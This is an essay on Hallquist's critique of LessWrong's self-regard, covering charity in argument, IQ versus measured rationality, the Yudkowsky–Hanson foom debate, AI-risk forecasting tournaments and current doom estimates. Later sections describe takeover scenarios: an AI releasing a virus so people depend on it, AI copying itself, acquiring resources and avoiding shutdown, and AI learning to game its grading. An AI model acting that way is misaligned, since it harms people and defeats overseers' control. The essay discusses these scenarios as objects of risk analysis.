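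Even if Alexander's version were entirely true, it would show only that warning signs sometimes give false alarms. To know how often, we would need to count the people who showed the same signs and were wrong. The case also gives little support for using IQ instead. Marshall was a doctor arguing with other doctors, and nothing suggests that an intelligence test would have distinguished him from them. Hallquist made a similar point about academic disputes, where nearly everyone has a PhD, so education can't separate the two sides.

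### What people meant by charity

Commenters on *Self-Congratulatory Rationalism* were using the word "charity" for several different habits, and Hallquist's objection is much stronger against some than others.

One commenter thought charity meant assuming that your opponent is arguing in good faith and isn't lying or trolling, though they may be ignorant, stupid or both. Hallquist's objection doesn't apply to this kind of charity, since you can assume that someone is sincere and still call their argument terrible.

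Others thought charity meant treating a comment as if a sane, intelligent person had made it, and giving up only when every attempt to find a sensible meaning had failed. The most stubborn defender of this view stressed that it was a working assumption, not a belief about the speaker, and argued that someone who never tries it will keep collecting false evidence that other people are stupid. A critic answered that sane, intelligent people say wrong things all the time, so assuming that the speaker is sane doesn't make the comment any more likely to be right. Another said that he had limited time and needed a filter for things "too stupid to waste time on".

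Philosophers have a more ambitious version of the principle of charity. One commenter explained that if someone says "pass me the hammer", you can understand them only by assuming that they have mostly true beliefs about hammers, passing, and who is in the room. Someone else replied that people's mistakes tend to be in the subjects they argue about. For example, a creationist knows that water is wet, but that won't come up much in an argument about creationism.

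A more practical suggestion was to ask before dismissing a remark that sounds wrong, by offering the speaker your best guesses at what they meant and letting them choose. For example, "people are entirely selfish" can mean something obviously false or something trivial, so a reader who guesses without asking may guess wrong. The commenter who argued for asking described a man whom several prominent members of a local meetup had accused of trolling. After a few hours of conversation, it turned out that he had misunderstood the topic and was bad at explaining himself.

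Hallquist's objection holds against people who go on assuming an argument makes sense when they no longer have evidence that it does. They can still ask what someone meant, which is usually the best way to get the accurate reading he wants. But his complaint about selectivity applies to all of these habits. One commenter explained that people need charity because they are too harsh on those they see as opponents. If so, they should correct most for outsiders and least for friends.

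Hallquist went too far, however, in saying that the merits of charity can't depend on the speaker's intelligence. Suppose a remark about statistics has a sensible meaning and a silly one. The sensible meaning is more likely if a statistician made the remark than if a stranger did, so even a reader who cares only about accuracy should consider who is speaking. The relevant trait is knowledge of the subject, and belonging to LessWrong is weak evidence of that.

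Much of the quarrel between Hallquist and Alexander comes from confusing what a person meant with whether that person is worth your time. Alexander's rough signs are a reasonable way to decide who is worth your time, because everyone has to ration attention. They don't justify reading an outsider less fairly once you have decided to reply.

### How closely does rationality follow IQ?

In a note added to his post, Hallquist said he thought the correlation between IQ and rationality was "weak at best" and asked whether anyone disagreed. One commenter did, saying that every rational person they had met was very smart, though many smart people weren't rational. Another went further than Hallquist and said IQ has "little to no correlation" with rationality, citing the psychologist Keith Stanovich.

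Stanovich had argued for years that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people think well. Bayesian Investor's *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), a review of his book of that name, says he presents extensive evidence that intelligence and rationality are "only weakly related". The British Psychological Society's article on this research, also titled *What intelligence tests miss*, says more cautiously that the correlations leave room for "substantial discrepancies" between the two, which does not mean that they are uncorrelated.

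In the best-known question on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Toplak, West and Stanovich reported in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011) that the test was a better predictor than measures of cognitive ability of how well people avoided common errors of judgement. It also correlated substantially with cognitive ability.

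In 2016 the same three psychologists published a much larger test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017) lists subtests that check whether people commit the gambler's fallacy, ignore sample sizes, or change their answer when a question is reworded. Others measure overconfidence, financial knowledge, superstition and belief in conspiracy theories. The psychologists gave the full test to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. The book's chapter on a shorter version, *Associations among the Subtests*, covers 11 of the subtests and 372 university students.

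The full test had a correlation of 0.695 with a measure of cognitive ability, and the short one had a correlation of 0.50. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also be the more rational about three times in four by the full test, and two times in three by the short one. So "weak at best" was wrong, at least for what this test measures. But the less intelligent person does better a quarter to a third of the time, so many intelligent people could still make terrible arguments.

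Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, thought the result badly damaged the authors' case that IQ tests ignore rationality. He noted that they had compared the CART with a short set of mostly verbal tests, and expected a fuller IQ test to show an even closer relation. His review mistakenly says that the CART shares over two thirds of its variance with IQ-type tests. The share is just under half (the square of the correlation), as he says in the same sentence. His more important criticism is that the authors declined to ask whether the CART predicts anything in people's lives that an IQ test doesn't. Without an answer, it is hard to know how much the new test adds.

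According to Scattered Thoughts, the authors reasonably argue in their defence that although reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, we still find it useful to say that an intelligent person has dyslexia.

Scattered Thoughts raises a problem that matters more for Hallquist. Anyone with the relevant education can see what the questions are testing, and people who can apply a rule of probability on an exam may not notice when they need it in daily life. A commenter predicted this difficulty in 2014, saying that people with ridiculous beliefs usually refuse to bet on them. They can reason well when they have to, so they would pass a test and go on believing. Plantinga, for example, would presumably solve the bat-and-ball problem. The kind of reasoning Hallquist worried about happens when people care about the answer, and the CART's correlation with IQ may be weak evidence of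 how well they reason then.

Another commenter gave a 20% chance that within five years, and a 40% chance that within ten, there would be a test that predicts rationality well enough for an employer to prefer it to an IQ test, even at a higher price. The CART appeared two years later. Scattered Thoughts says its writer would be tempted to use the short version when hiring for a job that needed rationality, even if it were "basically an IQ test". That partly fits the forecast, but the authors left open what the CART adds to an IQ test, so it would be generous to say that the forecast had come true by 2024. Bayesian Investor's *Rationality Quotient* (2017) calls the approach important but says that the book pays too little attention to the main problems with testing rationality.

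### LessWrong's own scores

Hallquist quotes Alexander's earlier statement that the average IQ on LessWrong was around 145, according to the forum's survey. Only about one person in 740 scores that high. Members reported their own scores, and there are good reasons to distrust the figure. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, discussing a similar survey, pointed out that tests may not be accurate above 135 and that people who have taken several probably report their best score.

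If the true average IQ was 130 and the CART's correlations held for the whole population, the average member would be more rational than about 84% of people at a correlation of 0.50, and 92% at 0.695. That would justify believing that members reason better than most people, but they would still be far from paragons of rationality. It would also give them little reason to favour each other over the scientists, philosophers and other academics they argue with, many of whom are just as clever.

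The survey also tested calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. If you are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the things you are 90% sure of will be true. Alexander said the survey had found overconfidence but gave no figures, so the thread doesn't show how large the errors were or whether other people would have done worse.

He offered the finding as a reason to defer more to intelligent people. But the CART counts overconfidence as irrational, and this group was overconfident despite its very high reported IQ. If the members' intelligence had not prevented their overconfidence, they could not expect to correct it by listening mainly to one another.

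## What the criticism means for confident views about AI risk

Hallquist's post makes no argument about AI, so it doesn't show how dangerous he thought AI was. AI came up in the comments, mostly to illustrate other points. Alexander mentioned people who ignore supporters of cryonics because they also say that computers will become smarter than humans. Dai thought that future AIs might be able to use Aaronson's procedure for reaching agreement, because they could compute exactly with the information in their minds.

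One short exchange was about the danger itself. Alexander had asked whether Aumann's theorem covers ethics, and a commenter on *Self-Congratulatory Rationalism* answered that if it did, unfriendly AI would be a "non-issue". Unfriendly AI is LessWrong's name for AI with goals that conflict with human welfare. The commenter seems to have meant that a very intelligent machine would work out what is right and so agree with us. Someone replied that this would remove the danger only if the people developing AI were ideal reasoners who had heard the warnings. Neither commenter mentioned motives. A con man may know that fraud is wrong, and a machine could likewise agree with us about ethics without caring. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it, but that is a separate theory and doesn't follow from Aumann's theorem.

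### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Hallquist's best-known example of a lasting disagreement was between Yudkowsky and Hanson over an intelligence explosion ("foom" in LessWrong slang), a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. Hallquist gave no examples of the smaller disagreements within MIRI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in a live debate in 2011. MIRI later published the debate as a free e-book. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that improved its own program would become better at improving it further, so a single project's AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks. Hanson replied that economies grow through many small innovations that spread from one firm to another, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "ems", computer emulations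 of particular human brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to use theories that had already worked on past cases, such as the economics of growth. Yudkowsky thought no past case was similar enough and tried to reason from how such an AI would work.

An economist writing for Econlib (2013) took Hanson's side. He pointed out that very intelligent people don't keep getting smarter, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. He summed up Yudkowsky's fallback position as "This time it's different" and his own as "I'll believe it when I see it." The first point is weak because programmers can rewrite an AI, but people can't rewrite their own brains. The second is true, but a process can level off far above human ability. Waiting to see is also a poor policy, because such an AI might kill you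 when it arrives.

Yudkowsky was less certain about some of this than his critics suggest. *New report*, which outlines his 2013 paper on the subject, describes the minimum conditions for starting a foom as a "great open uncertainty". He proposed stating rival theories precisely enough that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

Alexander wondered how real the dispute with Hanson was. He suspected that if both men had to write down probabilities for ems and for foom, look at each other's figures and say at gunpoint whether they wanted to adjust their own, they might do so. He added that they could still go on behaving exactly as before. He illustrated this with made-up figures that neither man had endorsed. If there were a 20% chance of ems, a 20% chance of foom and a 60% chance of something else, the world would still need people planning for each, just as the United States planned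 for both nuclear and conventional attacks during the Cold War.

This explains well why two people might work on different scenarios, but not why each would keep arguing that the other's scenario is unlikely.

The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky continued after its original terms had become dated. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander wrote that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008. But Hanson did expect AI to have large effects. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong member who sides with Yudkowsky quotes Hanson as expecting a transition, probably caused by AI, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. The same member professes "huge respect" for Hanson's rationality and says his latest arguments had no effect.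 Hallquist found it hard to believe that people could sincerely combine such respect with such disagreement, but this member seems to.

Alexander says Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has taken over the gradualist side of the argument. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before anyone builds a superintelligence. He made this measurable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online at length in 2021 and did not reach agreement either.

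### What Hallquist wrote about experts

Hallquist set out his views on deferring to experts in an October 2013 LessWrong post, *Trusting Expert Consensus*. A critical reply on the blog Vridar, *When Trusting the Expert Consensus Is Wrong* (2013), quotes his main rule, which is that outsiders should discount expert opinions they could have predicted "solely from information not relevant to the truth of the claims". For example, if you can guess a scholar's view of a miracle from the scholar's religion, you learn little from hearing it. The critic was happy to defer to experts on quantum physics or medicine, but thought the post mixed "impeccable logic and fundamental fallacies".

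Hallquist had looked for cases of a whole discipline converging on a stupid conclusion and thought they were hard to find. Readers replied that experts had resisted continental drift, black holes and the Earth's motion around the Sun. But the experts often had good reasons at the time. Before Tycho Brahe's observations in the sixteenth century, for example, astronomers did not have the data to show that Copernicus's model was better than Ptolemy's.

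He didn't apply his rule to AI risk in that quotation, but someone easily could. In 2013 you could have guessed fairly well whether a person feared an intelligence explosion by asking whether they read LessWrong. Reading LessWrong is not quite like the scholar's religion, since people there had also read the arguments. The rule doesn't favour the sceptics much either, because you could often guess that someone didn't fear an intelligence explosion if you knew they had never heard of it.

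Hallquist himself was not opposed to work on AI risk. The historian Richard Carrier reported that Hallquist hosted a guest post on the singularity by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and introduced it as a way for sceptics to examine the claims and decide for themselves. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that Hallquist had donated to fight AI risk when it was hard to find any AI expert who would endorse this. Donating doesn't require much confidence, since it can be worth paying to reduce a danger you think is unlikely.

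### The 2015 quarrel

In a longer and angrier article in 2015, Hallquist accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality" and of having "crackpot tendencies". Most of the article was about Yudkowsky. Alexander, replying on Slate Star Codex, counted four complaints in it, about quantum mechanics, philosophy, cryonics and diet. Hallquist's general charge would also apply to AI, though AI was not one of the four.

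Yudkowsky had argued that the rules of science are not the rules an ideal reasoner would follow. Hallquist replied that people are not ideal reasoners, and that throwing out the rules on those grounds was like abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. He thought the social side of science, in which other experts check your work, might be the only way for "mere mortals" to make progress on very hard questions. He also mocked Yudkowsky for offering to reveal the secret of consciousness to whoever won an auction for a day of his time.

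Alexander had good answers to several of Hallquist's specific criticisms. Hallquist said that Yudkowsky should have told readers of his quantum physics essays to look at other views, but Yudkowsky had said in the first essay that many physicists disagreed with him, and in a comment he advised readers to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trusted. Hallquist also said Yudkowsky was sure that cryonics would work. Yudkowsky had given the core technology an 80 to 90% chance of working, but he refused to give a number for humanity surviving long enough to use it, which he called the weakest link. Alexander's rough guess at the overall figure was close to Hanson's 6%. The average person signed up for cryonics gave it 12%.

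Alexander also pointed out that Hallquist, who had dismissed Thomas Aquinas's arguments and given up after twenty pages on a book defending them, was hardly deferential himself. But Alexander conceded part of the charge. He found Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time" and had told him so. Yudkowsky had referred him to an essay arguing that you should keep track of your uncertainty privately and not worry much about broadcasting it.

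In his rejoinder, which a late commenter quoted under the 2014 post, Hallquist said Alexander had misunderstood him. He accepted that Yudkowsky was willing to publish, but complained that Yudkowsky published "only to enlighten us lesser rationalists" and did not see criticism as necessary for finding out whether he was right. Hallquist called this rejecting the social process of science.

Alexander had already quoted a passage that counts against this, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he mostly relied on the fact that neither Aaronson, nor Hanson, nor any of several thousand readers had told him his physics was wrong. So he did treat publication as a check. It was a weak check, because a blog's readers have no duty to look for mistakes and most of them can't recognise one in quantum mechanics, whereas a referee at least has to read the paper. Similarly, one of Alexander's commenters preferred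 academic philosophy to LessWrong because philosophers have to answer objections, however long it takes.

This matters more for AI than for quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky had complained that philosophy is no use to someone who has to build a solution and find out, "possibly fatally", whether it was right. Anyone trying to make a superintelligence safe is in that position. That is a good reason to be impatient, but also to want as many hostile reviewers as possible, because there may be no second attempt.

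### Can a group's rationality support its fears?

LessWrong's members have sometimes cited the community's rationality as a reason to take its views on AI seriously. A critic once told Wei Dai that this was circular. The critic said that Dai called LessWrong rational because its members worried about AI, automatically counted communities that didn't worry about AI as less rational, and then took comfort that such a rational community shared his worry.

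The objection is sound against anyone who reasons this way, whether or not it was fair to Dai. The way the group formed makes the objection stronger. Yudkowsky was writing about AI before he founded LessWrong. He wrote the Sequences partly to prepare people to think about it, and readers who found him convincing tended to stay.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the danger from AI is real. You meet a group chosen for some unrelated reason, in which you would expect 60% of members to be worried if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. A random member is three times as likely to be worried if the danger is real, so finding that one is worried should raise your estimate to 75%. Now suppose that people join the group only if they are already worried. You would hear the same fears from its members whether or not the danger was real, so your estimate should stay at 50%, no matter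 how many members there are or how high their IQs are.

LessWrong was never as extreme as the second group. Hanson was there from the start, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion* lists critics of the idea. But agreement among LessWrong's members is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Holden Karnofsky made a version of Hallquist's complaint directly about AI in 2012, two years before Hallquist's post. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* assessed MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for the charity evaluator GiveWell. One of his objections was that the institute and its supporters seemed to believe they had superior general rationality, and he knew of no compelling evidence that they did. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear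 writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

I think the charge of circularity affects only the group's testimony. An argument that a superintelligent AI would be hard to control is as good as its premises, whoever makes it, and a reader who can check the premises doesn't need to know whether LessWrong is rational. But few readers can check everything. The case for expecting extinction depends on judgements about technology that doesn't exist yet, and a reader who can't assess those judgements has to consider who is making them. Hallquist's warning about clever people also applies here, because a community that is good at constructing arguments will produce persuasive ones for false conclusions too.

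Testimony from people who came to the question independently of LessWrong is stronger evidence. By 2015, Alexander could say that many AI experts had endorsed the cause. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose standing in AI doesn't come from LessWrong, now warns that we don't know how to keep a superintelligence under control.

### When forecasters compared reasons

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament close to Alexander's imaginary experiment, but with prizes rather than a gun as the incentive. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes how 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the chances of various disasters. They worked alone at first and then in teams, where they read each other's reasons and tried to persuade one another.

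The superforecasters and experts did not converge on AI. The median superforecaster ended up giving a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so selection is a problem with this sample of experts too.

The tournament's online format was not designed for examining a particular disagreement, so the institute ran a second study on AI alone. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

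The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. But much of the disagreement was about timing, because over the next thousand years the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, and the worried group gave 40%.

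These results count against Alexander's guess that people would converge if someone forced them to write down numbers, and fit better with Dai's suggestion that people start from different priors. The sceptics thought an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, while the worried group thought that creating something smarter than humans was obviously dangerous. Eight weeks of discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it doesn't show which of these starting points is right.

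### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared the 2022 predictions with what had happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. The institute also checked three standard tests of AI:

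| Test | Experts' probability of the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| General knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Questions on long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the questions that could be settled, including those not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

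Yudkowsky and Christiano had also forecast whether AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his own estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. The result counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only by about two to one, and neither man had thought a gold medal likely. AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad problems.

People who dismissed the community because it expected too much of AI were mistaken, and the community deserves credit for taking the possibility of powerful AI seriously so early. But nobody has yet been able to test a forecast of extinction. Fast progress is only one part of the argument for catastrophe, and someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will become can still be wrong about what it will do. The unexpectedly fast progress should make a sceptic less confident that there is plenty of time, but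 it is much weaker evidence about whether engineers can make a superintelligence safe.

They don't settle the argument about foom either. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, defends the old picture, in which a much more powerful kind of AI appears suddenly in an unprepared world. According to the essay, the breakthrough would come from a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and the human brain shows that one can exist. But its writer admits that most AI safety researchers now regard this scenario as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified, and that some of them laugh at it.

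### How sure is the community now?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, stated the most confident view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone will die. Asterisk's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, reports that they want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips.

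Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so people have to turn to the AI for cures. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to argue that something much smarter than us would find a way to win, not to predict this particular disaster. The reviewer had never found that part of the case implausible. A much less friendly reader complained in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book was vague and did not argue for its thesis.

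Lawfare's reviewer makes a more useful criticism, saying that the thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals we want, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Someone who was 90% sure of the gloomy answer to each, and treated them as independent, would be about 73% sure of the conclusion. That would be terrifying, but it is well short of the certainty expressed in the book's title.

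Yudkowsky would reject this calculation. He has long objected to breaking a prediction into steps and multiplying their probabilities, because the steps are usually related and there may be other routes to the same result. One of the critical essays on the wiki's list discusses whether an intelligence explosion needs many things to go right or could happen in any of several ways, and the same question applies to extinction. The objection is a fair one to the 73% figure, but it doesn't show that the true figure is close to 100%.

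Most of the community is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, although what it considers moderate can surprise an outsider. *Foom & Doom 1* refers, in quotation marks, to "optimists" who put the chance of doom at 50% or less. Asterisk's reviewer says that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but agree less about whether this would lead to extinction. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one that killed most people.

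In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards AI for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. Christiano has spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden intelligence explosion, so his warning doesn't depend on it. The three-year deadline makes the warning easier to check than a forecast for 2100, but the word "high" is vague. If he meant 30%, for example, a takeover by late 2029 would still be less likely than not, and the absence of one would be only modest evidence that he was wrong.
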